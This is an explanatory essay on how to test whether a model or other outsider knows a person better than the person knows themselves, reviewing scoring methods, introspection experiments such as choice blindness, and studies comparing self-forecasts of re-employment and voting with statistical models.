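# Testing whether a model knows a person better than they know themselves

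## What it would mean for a model to know a person better

Companies and researchers now build computer models of individual people. A streaming service ranks films based on what a subscriber has watched. A chatbot with a memory stores facts about its user. A digital twin is a language model that receives rich data on one real person and answers questions as that person would. People often say such systems know us better than we know ourselves. Long before language models existed, psychologists were testing a version of that claim by comparing how well people knew themselves with how well a friend or parent knew them. Much of what they learned about designing the test also applies to machines.

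The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the strongest form of the claim at the World Economic Forum in January 2020, arguing that anyone with enough biological knowledge, data and computing power "can understand me better than I understand myself" (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). The firms that build the models tend to promise less. Simile, a start-up that sells simulations of customers to large companies, says its model "predicts human behavior in any situation". Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, told the podcast Latent Space, in *Simulation*, that his twins reproduced people's responses 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own, so he was not claiming that the twins surpass the person. On August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on what he calls personal superintelligence, as Osmonbekov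 (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. The essay promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", but an agent could fit that description and still know much less about its user than the user does.

Sometimes a model seems to know a person better than they know themselves only because it remembers facts about them. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026) describes asking an AI assistant about a child's rash. The assistant gave a medical answer, then asked whether the child was a patient or a grandchild. The effect is uncanny, but Blashki already knew about the patients and the grandchildren.

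### Five claims in one sentence

Harari's speech combines several abilities. The outsider knows a person's personality type, political views, fears and hopes, then predicts and manipulates their feelings and decisions, and finally decides on their behalf. These abilities need different tests because a different kind of fact settles whether the outsider has each one. For prediction, that fact is the outcome researchers score the prediction against, called the criterion.

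Claims about future behavior are the easiest to check. For example, a gym's door log will show whether a person went on Thursday. The log doesn't depend on what the person or the model predicted, so it can show that both were wrong.

Present attitudes are harder, because researchers usually treat a person's own answer as the standard for what they think about a topic such as public surveillance. A model can match that answer, perhaps better than the person does when asked again, since people are not perfectly consistent. But it is hard to see what it would mean for the model to be right and the person wrong. Park distinguishes attitude from behavior by whether the stakes are real. In some of Simile's experiments, for example, people shop in an online store and receive what they buy.

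There is no log of a person's reasons for acting, such as why they took a job. Experimenters get around this by causing the behavior themselves, so they know at least one of its causes, and then asking people to explain what they did.

The claim is least paradoxical for bodily and mental states. A thermometer measures a fever more accurately than the patient can guess it, and nobody finds that unsettling. The interesting cases are when a device or model detects an illness or a depressive episode before the person notices anything, as judged by a later diagnosis.

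The last version concerns what the person will later endorse. A model might predict that someone will regret moving to another city, and the test is the person's own later judgment. That judgment does not exist yet when the model makes the prediction, and it may differ at one year and at ten. If the model also gave the person advice in the meantime, it may have helped produce the judgment that confirms its prediction.

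Success on one version is weak evidence for another, even where two versions look close. HugAgent, a benchmark by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, interviewed 54 people and then tested language models on 1,742 items about them, covering subjects such as universal health care and housing density. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, the best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 77.56% of the time. The best result fell to 68.61% when models had to predict how the same people would answer in a new hypothetical situation. When participants were asked again two weeks later, their answers agreed with their earlier ones 85.66% of the time. On health care, one model correctly judged whether a person's attitude would shift in only 49.36% of cases, but when it correctly predicted a shift, it got the direction right 88.89% of the time.

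Whether people know themselves better than others know them also depends on the trait. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) tested Simine Vazire's proposal that people are the better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, and that others are the better judges of traits that carry strong praise or blame. If something similar holds for models, anyone claiming that a model knows a person better will need to specify what it knows better.

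### The form of a test

Every test of the claim needs a question, a criterion, the model's prediction, the person's own prediction (a self-forecast) and a rule for scoring the two. Studies leave out the self-forecast more often than any other part. Whether 80% accuracy is good for a model predicting someone's purchases depends on how accurately the shopper would have predicted them. Vazire makes the same point about friends in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), writing that it is hard to say how much self-knowledge people have without something to compare it with.

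Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, ran a test with all five parts, using friends and relatives in place of a model. They first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict 25 everyday behaviors in themselves and in others they know well. The residents thought people predict their own behavior better, by a wide margin, on everything except laughing. Then 80 students rated how much they talk on the phone, argue, watch television and so on, compared with the average person, and up to three people close to each student rated the student on the same scale. For the criterion, the students wore a small device for four days that recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and assistants coded what they heard.

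Across the 20 behaviors that the recordings captured well enough, the students' ratings of themselves correlated with the recorded behavior at 0.26 on average. The ratings of people who knew them, taken together, did equally well, and a single friend's ratings correlated at 0.23. The recordings supported neither the residents' belief that people know themselves best nor the opposite view that others see us more clearly.

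The earlier studies that Vazire and Mehl review show how much the criterion matters. In one laboratory study, acquaintances' reports agreed with coded behavior at 0.44 and self-reports at 0.28. In another study, people predicted their own life events over six months more accurately than those close to them did, but the researchers learned what had happened by asking the people themselves. A criterion taken from self-reports favors self-predictions, because the same habits of memory and self-presentation shape both the prediction and the report used to check it.

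*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reports the best-known result about machines. The researchers trained a computer model to predict personality from Facebook Likes, using 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of Facebook friends. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Facebook's Infection*, reported that the model needed ten Likes to be more accurate than a colleague and 300 to be more accurate than a spouse. Because accuracy was measured against people's own descriptions of themselves, the study could show that the model predicts those descriptions better than a friend does, but this measure could not show that the model knows people better than they know themselves.

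In one part of the study, the computer's judgments predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgments did, and they predicted some outcomes better than people's self-rated personality scores did. This sounds like the strong claim, and I think many readers have taken it that way.

But a personality score is not a person's prediction of their own behavior. Nobody asked the volunteers to predict their own drug use, even though they had good information about it.

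### Conditions for a fair comparison

That example breaks the simplest condition, that the person and the model must answer the same question. A questionnaire about sociability is not a forecast of gym visits, even if the two are correlated. If the outcome being predicted is attendance on ten particular days, the person and the model should each give a probability for every day.

The model and the person should also make their predictions at the same time. A model that updates every night will beat a forecast the person made a month ago simply because it has an extra month of data. Vazire and Mehl's study has a small flaw of this kind. The students rated themselves before the recordings began, but their friends and relatives received questionnaires after the recordings had ended, and some may have spent part of those four days with the student. The effect was probably slight because everyone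 was rating general habits, but it could decide the result when the forecasts are about specific events.

Whether the model and the person should have the same records is more contentious. A model may work from three years of door logs that the gym-goer has never looked at. If the model predicts more accurately, but the person catches up after an hour with the same logs, the model's advantage came from having the records. That advantage is still useful, and someone deciding whether to rely on the model may care only about the comparison in which the person hasn't studied the logs, since it resembles ordinary life. Testing the stronger claim, that the model has detected something about the person that the person cannot see, requires giving both of them the logs. Even then their information differs, because the person also has intentions and memories that no log contains, and researchers can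 give those to the model only by asking the person about them.

The records must not contain the answer, either. *Predicting human behaviour* (Stafford, 2026) sets out an argument by Dokyun Lee that treats prediction as a list of pairs, each a situation and its outcome. A model that has already seen a pair can return it without understanding anything, and estimating an outcome between two known pairs is not much harder. The real test is a situation outside the range of the data. Stafford concludes that language models will be useless there, which seems too strong given the HugAgent results on new situations. Even so, a test made of questions close to those in the interview measures recall.

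Finally, the model and the person should have no contact before scoring. If an app tells its user that they will skip the gym on Thursday, the user may stay at home because of the message, or go to prove it wrong. Either way, the forecast is a performative prediction, one that changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Researchers can avoid this with a sealed prediction, which they record in advance and hide from the person until the outcome is known. Sealing the model's forecast does not stop the person's own forecast from affecting the outcome, since someone who has just told a researcher that they will go on Thursday may go because they said so. A careful study would therefore include a group who are not asked to predict their own behavior.

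### Accuracy, correlation, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It suits yes-or-no answers but ignores confidence. If any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same credit.

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. It ignores the overall level, so a person who always predicts exactly twice as many visits as they make gets a 1. The figures of 0.26 and 0.56 above are correlations across people, so they measure how well someone can tell more talkative students from less talkative ones, or more open Facebook users from less open ones. A forecaster could do that well without knowing which days a given student would spend talking.

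Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, an event happens on about 70% of the days they give it a 0.7 chance.

The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

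Suppose a person forecasts their gym visits for ten days, giving a probability of 0.9 for five of the days and 0.7 for the other five, and then goes only on the 0.9 days. Each 0.9 day adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each 0.7 day adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the average is 0.25. A model that gives 0.5 every day adds 0.25 each day, so it also averages 0.25.

| Measure | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting above 0.5 as "will go" | 5 of 10 | none, since 0.5 favors neither answer |
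| Correlation with attendance | 1.0 | undefined, since the forecast never varies |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0 | 0.25 |

Although the person and the model tied, only the person distinguished the days they attended from the days they missed. They gave every day they attended a higher probability than every day they missed, but they were too optimistic. Replacing each 0.9 with 1 and each 0.7 with 0 would make their forecast perfect. No such relabeling could separate the days in the model's forecast, because it gave them all the same probability.

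Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows this. The score equals the calibration error, minus how well the forecasts separate days with different attendance rates, plus the variability of the outcomes. The sum is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 for the person and 0 − 0 + 0.25 for the model. The model is perfectly calibrated but has no information about which day is which, whereas the person has all of that information but gives poorly calibrated probabilities.

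With only ten days and two distinct forecasts, a correction worked out afterward will make almost anyone's forecasts look better than they are, so a fair test would fit the correction on one stretch of days and score it on the next. Recalibration also requires a record of past forecasts, which few people keep. By this score, someone who must act on the raw probabilities has no reason to prefer the person to the model, but someone who can learn how the person tends to exaggerate has good reason to. A study that reports only one score therefore cannot settle who knows better, because the loser may have lacked knowledge or merely overstated it.

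Vazire and Mehl found that self-ratings and ratings by others often predicted behavior independently, so each added information that the other lacked. The same can be true of a person's self-forecast and a model's forecast. The model's incremental validity is how much it improves prediction when added to the self-forecast. For most practical purposes, that matters more than whether the person or the model is more accurate.

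The gym example also shows that a model may need to know little about a person to get a respectable score. If half of all members attend on a typical day, 0.5 is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a group, and anyone can know it without having met the person. Knowledge of the individual is the accuracy a model adds beyond what base rates and demographic facts provide. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore compared twins given a full record of a person with versions given only demographics or nothing at all.

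Evidence on the five claims comes from separate lines of research. Forecasts checked against records bear on behavior, and digital twins scored against people's own answers bear mostly on attitudes. Studies of early detection concern illness and mood. Later verdicts, including regret and patients' treatment choices, bear on endorsement. Experiments on advice bear on whether a model has predicted a person or changed them. The oldest line of research concerns reasons, and in it psychologists began to doubt people's authority on themselves well before there were machines to compare them with.

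## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that introspection, or looking inward, gives people little or no access to the processes behind their judgments and choices, such as liking a film or taking a job. They accepted that people know a great deal about what they feel, intend and attend to, but doubted that people can observe what caused those feelings and choices.

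### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

The best-known evidence came from a failed experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson tried to sway shoppers by changing the smell of garments. When they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, people picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right-hand side.

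In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

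People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to that impact. Other students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said that it had.

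Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A cue can also contribute to a response without being its main cause.

That last problem is serious in the detergent experiment, where 10% of students gave the target word without any cue. About half of the cued students who gave it would therefore have given it anyway. A student who said they thought of the word because their mother used that detergent may have been right, but the data don't show which students were.

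Much of the remaining evidence came from other researchers' experiments, many of them on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. Participants typically denied that the experimental treatment had influenced them. *When replication fails* (2024) discusses a failed attempt by many laboratories to repeat a standard version, in which people write an essay against their own views, and those who feel they chose freely to write it are supposed to change their attitudes more. If a treatment has no effect, the people who denied its influence were correct, so participants may have made fewer errors than Nisbett and Wilson counted. However, this is only one type of dissonance experiment, and the stocking study does not depend on it.

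### Observers who were never there

People who wrongly explain their own behavior may have introspected poorly or not introspected at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Nisbett and Wilson asked what observers would say if they knew only a description of the experiment.

Observers said much the same as the participants. For example, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Their participants insisted that the other witnesses had not affected them, and people who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that witnesses would make no difference.

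Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most direct comparison. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, reported excellent grades, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether participants were told they would meet her. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five details had influenced each judgment. Observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

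| Judgment | Correlation between participants' and observers' answers | Correlation between participants' answers and the details' real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

If the participants could observe the causes of their own judgments, they would have had information that the observers lacked, and their answers should have been different and more accurate. Instead, both groups seem to have relied on the same common theories about what makes people like someone or think them clever. Such theories, like the common belief that good grades make a person seem intelligent, could also explain the cases where participants were right. Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose answers correlated with the real effects at 0.98.

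Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for self-awareness, under which a person's explanation must be more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description, as well as correct. They imagine someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. That person may just have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. The check uses private knowledge, but it doesn't require observing what caused the enjoyment.

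Each correlation in the table compares group averages for only five details, so a figure such as 0.14 is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Averaging also hides individual differences. If one participant was put off by the spilled coffee and another was charmed by it, both could have reported this correctly and the average would show no effect.

In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticized the experiment's statistics, reanalyzed it, and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and suggested asking under what conditions people have access rather than whether they do.

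### Explaining a choice one did not make

In the stocking study, the evidence that people were wrong came from the group as a whole. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it.

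Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened, and at most 26% when counting what they said in interviews afterward. They detected somewhat more switches when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Of the people who noticed none of the switches, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a second experiment, in which 80 people detected 27.5% of the switches.

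The researchers call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Psychologists call this confabulation, sincerely giving an explanation that has no basis in what happened. Other participants described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn, so they remembered something of their real choice.

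Some participants may have noticed the switches without reporting them. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out participants having been afraid to speak up, but recent research suggests otherwise. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) gave participants hints that the experimenter was less than competent, and participants then reported more of the switches. This fits the idea that people sometimes notice a mismatch but defer to an experimenter who seems competent, though the hints may also have made them look more carefully.

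In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers at Tübingen measured participants' pupils and found that they widened after a switch whether or not the participant reported it. The researchers conclude that people detect the switch but hesitate to say so. This seems a little too strong, because a pupil can respond to something the person is not aware of. If they are right, participants gave many of their explanations just to play along, and we could learn little about introspection from them.

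Even if people noticed nothing, the experiment leaves an important gap. It can prove that dark hair was not why someone chose a blonde woman, but it cannot show what the reason was. The experimenter knows that the participant is wrong without knowing the correct answer. (Accepting the wrong face can also change which face people prefer later, a separate problem for anyone who uses later approval as evidence.)

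### Better questions and better measurements

Several replies to Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often invent reasons but argue that this isn't inevitable. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the accuracy of what people say about their thinking depends on what researchers ask and when. People who talk aloud while solving a puzzle can report the thoughts they are attending to, but if a researcher later asks why they did something, they may have to infer the answer. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked this second, harder kind of question, though often within seconds of the response. They conceded that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them.

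In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of coaching by repeating the face experiment with 30 students. After two of the three switches, the experimenter asked the usual question. After the other, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them look at it. The experimenter led the student back to the moment of choosing and asked how they had made the choice, for example where they looked first and what happened next, but never asked why. Students detected 80% of the switches followed by an interview and 33% of the others.

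That is a large difference, but it is mainly evidence about memory. The interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the face they had chosen, so they would be expected to notice a different one. The interviewer also knew which photographs were switched. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the recordings contain no hints about the faces, and that having someone else handle the cards would have changed the trick. More fundamentally, nobody checked the students' accounts of how they had decided, and a student who remembers the right face may still be wrong about what attracted them to it.

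A newer experiment does check such accounts, and it is the strongest evidence that people know something about their own choices that others cannot work out. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed on nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, and the researchers varied these from one choice to the next. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

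The correlation between each person's stated and calculated weights across the nine features averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving these people out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less reliable about how they had combined the features, for instance whether they had weighed everything or just counted advantages. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

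The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, these experts expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices and paid the observers according to how accurately they inferred that participant's weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices, even though these observers had more information than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study.

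These results only partly refute Nisbett and Wilson. They count against them by showing that people were more accurate than observers, which Nisbett and Wilson did not predict would generally be the case. But Nisbett and Wilson did predict that people would be accurate when the causes were noticeable and plausible. Here the features appeared in a table and were obviously relevant, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers did not ask about influences such as an option's place on the screen, which is closer to what fooled the stocking shoppers. They add that the participants' advantage might come from remembering past choices or knowing their own habits, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

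People may also know less about their reasons for choices in other areas, such as food. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods and rank nine features by importance. For only 12.9% of participants, the feature they ranked first matched the one their choices implied was most important, close to the 11% expected if each feature were equally likely to match. Some of the mismatch is probably measurement error, because 27 choices are few for working out which of nine features matters most to someone.

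*People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) may help reconcile the findings. It links confident confabulation to decisions that rest on weak internal evidence. A quick preference between two strangers' faces may give people little to report, so they make up a reason. Someone who has consistently refused to live near heavy traffic across a hundred choices has much more evidence to draw on.

The claim that people know their own attitudes is easier to defend than the claim that they know what causes them. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 replications of a study using a timed sorting task designed to detect attitudes people might not be aware of. In all 17, participants could predict the pattern of their own results toward different social groups. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), skeptics have misread the stocking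 study by faulting introspection for not finding the causes of an impression, which was never its proper target. A shopper may know that the stockings on the right seemed better made but have no way to tell that their position produced the impression.

### From being wrong to being known

Someone who says that a model knows us better than we know ourselves may cite these experiments as evidence that people get their own reasons wrong. They would also need to show that an outsider gets those reasons right more often.

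Nisbett and Wilson's own results don't support that second half. In the counselor experiment, the observers were about as inaccurate as the participants on three of the four judgments. Nisbett and Wilson also report that their own advance predictions about which details would matter were generally no more accurate than the participants' explanations. They learned that position affected the choice of stockings by counting what 52 people chose, but the count gave no information specific to any one shopper.

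An outsider who knows only the base rate can score higher than the people themselves. Suppose an item's position influences 60 of 100 shoppers. A model that predicts this influence for every shopper is right 60 times. If 10 of the 60 report the influence and everyone else denies it, the shoppers are right only 50 times, counting the 10 who report it and the 40 who were unaffected. The model scores higher, but its answers don't distinguish the 60 from the 40. The shoppers' answers partly do, since everyone who reported an influence was correct.

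A convincing experiment would have to find out what influenced each person, which would take more than one choice per person. Each participant could make a few hundred choices between homes while a computer randomly varied the features. These should include obvious influences such as price, some that people rarely suspect, such as position on the screen, and a few that probably make no difference. Because the variation is random, researchers could estimate a feature's effect on a person by comparing that person's choices with and without it. The participant and the model would then each estimate how much every feature had mattered, and the researchers would score both against the effects estimated from the choices.

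Researchers should show the model only some of a person's choices and calculate the correct answers from the rest. Morris and colleagues showed observers the same choices they had used to calculate the true weights. A program that repeated their calculation would have gotten a perfect score, even where the calculation was wrong about the person.

Testing three versions of the model would also help. The first would receive only a description of the experiment, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The second would also receive the average effect of each feature on other people, and the third would receive the participant's own choices as well. Only the third version's improvement over the second would count as knowledge of the individual. Some participants should also see a summary of their own choices before answering, which would give them some of the evidence the third version has. The hidden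 influences should be new, because a language model's training data may include the stocking study, and the model could then identify position as the influence from memory.

In the experiments by Nisbett and Wilson and by Morris and colleagues, the outsiders were people, not models. Morris and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do, since a program can analyze a hundred choices far more systematically than a person reading through them. Binder and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models as both subjects and outsiders. As *Self-Interpretability* (2025) recounts, they trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt without producing them, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could.

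## Forecasts by models and by people, checked against what people did

Many of a person's actions leave a record, unlike their reasons. An employment agency can see when someone starts a new job, and an election office can see who voted. Few studies have scored both a model's forecasts and people's forecasts about themselves against such records. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) did so for newly unemployed people in Germany.

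### Three predictions about finding a job

In late 2012 and early 2013, a survey company telephoned people in five German regions four to six weeks after they had become unemployed and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to get a job in the next six months. Van den Berg and colleagues matched 1,158 of the answers to official employment records, which showed whether each person had found a job. They also obtained a forecast from each person's caseworker at the employment agency. Caseworkers usually met a new client for about 50 minutes and recorded whether they expected the client to find work within six months.

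The model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and averages their predictions. The researchers trained it on people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier. It used age, sex, education, last job and up to seven years of work, earnings and benefit history, but not people's forecasts about themselves.

To compare the three, the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a prediction that the person would find a job. Of the people in the study, 53% found one.

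| Source of the prediction | Share predicted to find a job | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Job seekers | 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The model made correct forecasts for about 20 more people, out of 1,158, than the job seekers did, but among women the self-forecasts were slightly more accurate than the model's. All three did only slightly better than predicting a job for everyone, which would have been right 53% of the time.

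The job seekers were far too optimistic. Of them, 48% said they were 100% certain to find work, but only 66% of that group did. Of those who put their chances at 50%, 29% found a job. Their answers give a Brier score of about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone.

Yet job seekers who gave themselves a higher chance of finding work were generally more likely to find it, though their estimates were too extreme. The share who found work was 23% among those who gave themselves no chance, 52% among those who said 80%, and 61% among those who said 90%.

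Van den Berg and colleagues tried to correct for the exaggeration by counting only answers above 87% as a yes, so that the share of yeses matched the share of people who found work. This changed the accuracy very little, partly because 560 people answered 100%, and no correction can separate the 372 of them who found a job from the 188 who did not.

Jobseekers and caseworkers also made different kinds of mistakes, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. About 90% of the jobseekers who found a job had put their chances above 50%, but so had 68% of those who did not. Caseworkers were wrong about many more of the people who found work, but they predicted a job for fewer of those who didn't find one. An agency that mainly wants to avoid overlooking people at risk of long unemployment might therefore prefer the caseworkers' forecasts, even though they were the least accurate.

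Two features of the study put the human forecasters at a disadvantage. The caseworkers generally made their judgments several weeks before the interviews, so they had less information. The employment records covered only jobs with social security contributions, so the study counted a person who correctly predicted that they would soon be working as wrong if they were self-employed. The researchers think such cases were rare.

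### What the job seekers added

A tie in accuracy could mean that the model's and the job seekers' predictions were based on the same information, or on different information that was about equally useful. Researchers can test this by measuring incremental validity, which is how much one prediction improves accuracy when added to the other.

Van den Berg and colleagues scored the predictions with R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, which runs from 0 for a prediction with no value to 1 for a perfect one. Used as simple yes-or-no predictions, the model scored 0.084 and the self-forecasts scored 0.076. Together they would have scored 0.084 if the self-forecasts had only repeated what the model drew from the records, and 0.160 if the two had not overlapped at all. They scored 0.130, so the self-forecasts explained some variation that the model's predictions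 did not, about three fifths of what the self-forecasts could explain alone.

According to the equation behind that figure, the chance of finding a job was 14% when both the model and the job seeker predicted no job, 40% when only the model predicted one, 42% when only the job seeker did, and 67% when both did. It is therefore still useful to ask the job seeker after seeing the model's prediction, because the answer changes the estimate by about 27 percentage points, whichever outcome the model predicted.

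An overoptimistic forecast can still be useful. In the equation, a job seeker's yes counts as evidence worth 27 points, because people who said yes did that much better than otherwise similar people who said no. Optimism that everyone shares doesn't affect that difference.

The study can't show what the job seekers knew. Some may already have had an offer, or an employer who had promised to take them back. Others may have been ill or not very interested in working. More records of the kind the model already had would probably not have supplied this information. When the researchers added monthly employment histories going back up to 25 years, for a total of more than 1,800 variables, the model hardly improved.

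It is also unclear whether people's forecasts reflect only self-knowledge. Someone who has already signed a job contract can predict their employment very well without any insight into their own character. The model had a similar advantage, because it had information about how workers with similar histories had usually fared, which few people know.

The yes-or-no comparison also overstates the job seekers' accuracy relative to the model's. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, R-squared rose to 0.134 for the model but only to 0.093 for the self-forecasts. Combining the two gave 0.174, which is 0.040 more than the model alone and 0.081 more than the self-forecasts alone. By this measure, the model was the better single predictor, but each source had information the other lacked.

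Caseworkers' judgments explained a little more of the variation, but most of it remained unexplained even with all the sources combined. The best practical rule from the equation was to predict a job only when both the model and the job seeker did. It was right 66.2% of the time, 1.5 points better than the model alone. The researchers derived the rule from the same people they scored it on, so it might do less well with others.

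### Past votes against stated plans

Voting records should give a model a better chance, because they contain earlier instances of the behavior being predicted. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) matched 29,403 interviews from seven surveys to public records of who had voted. The surveys covered the 2008 US presidential election, a 2009 election in New Jersey and the 2011 recall elections for Wisconsin's state senate.

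Many people who said they would vote did not. They included 13% of those who said they were "almost certain" to vote in 2008, 17% of those who said they would "definitely" vote in Wisconsin, and 54% of those who said they planned to vote in New Jersey. Researchers had long known about this kind of error, which is consistent with people wanting to sound like good citizens.

More surprisingly, many people who said they would not vote did. The share was 29% in New Jersey, 40% in Wisconsin and 55% in the 2008 surveys. Only 201 people in the 2008 surveys said they would not vote, but predicting that all of them would vote would have been more accurate than their own predictions.

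Rogers and Aida then compared the self-forecasts with a simple statistical model that used only a person's age, gender and whether they had voted in two earlier elections. The table shows the share of variation in turnout that each explained, using a measure similar to R-squared. All the figures take account of age and gender.

| Election | Self-forecast | Past votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
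| 2009 New Jersey | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

Past votes predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts in every election. When the two conflicted, past votes were usually the better guide. In 2008, 76% of people who had voted in both earlier elections but said they would not vote this time did vote. Among people who had voted in neither but were almost certain they would vote this time, 65% did. Turnout for the same two groups was 66% and 40% in New Jersey, and 82% and 56% in Wisconsin.

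Self-forecasts still added information that the voting records lacked. Among people who had voted in both earlier elections, 94% of those who said they were almost certain to vote in 2008 did so, compared with 76% of those who said they would not. But the forecasts added less to the voting records than the job seekers' forecasts had added to the random forest. This is probably because voting is largely a habit, which a record of past behavior captures well. Finding a job depends more on recent events that only the job seeker may know about. New Jersey's low figures for past votes fit this explanation, since the survey there included only people who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, who have no settled habit.

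People may forecast their own voting poorly because they don't think about their past votes. To test this, the Wisconsin survey asked a random half of 5,100 people whether they had voted in an April election for the state's supreme court before asking whether they would vote in the coming recall election. The other half answered the questions in the opposite order. Although 80% of people correctly recalled whether they had voted in April, being asked about it first made almost no difference to their forecasts. In that group, 80.4% correctly predicted whether they would vote, compared with 80.3% of the others.

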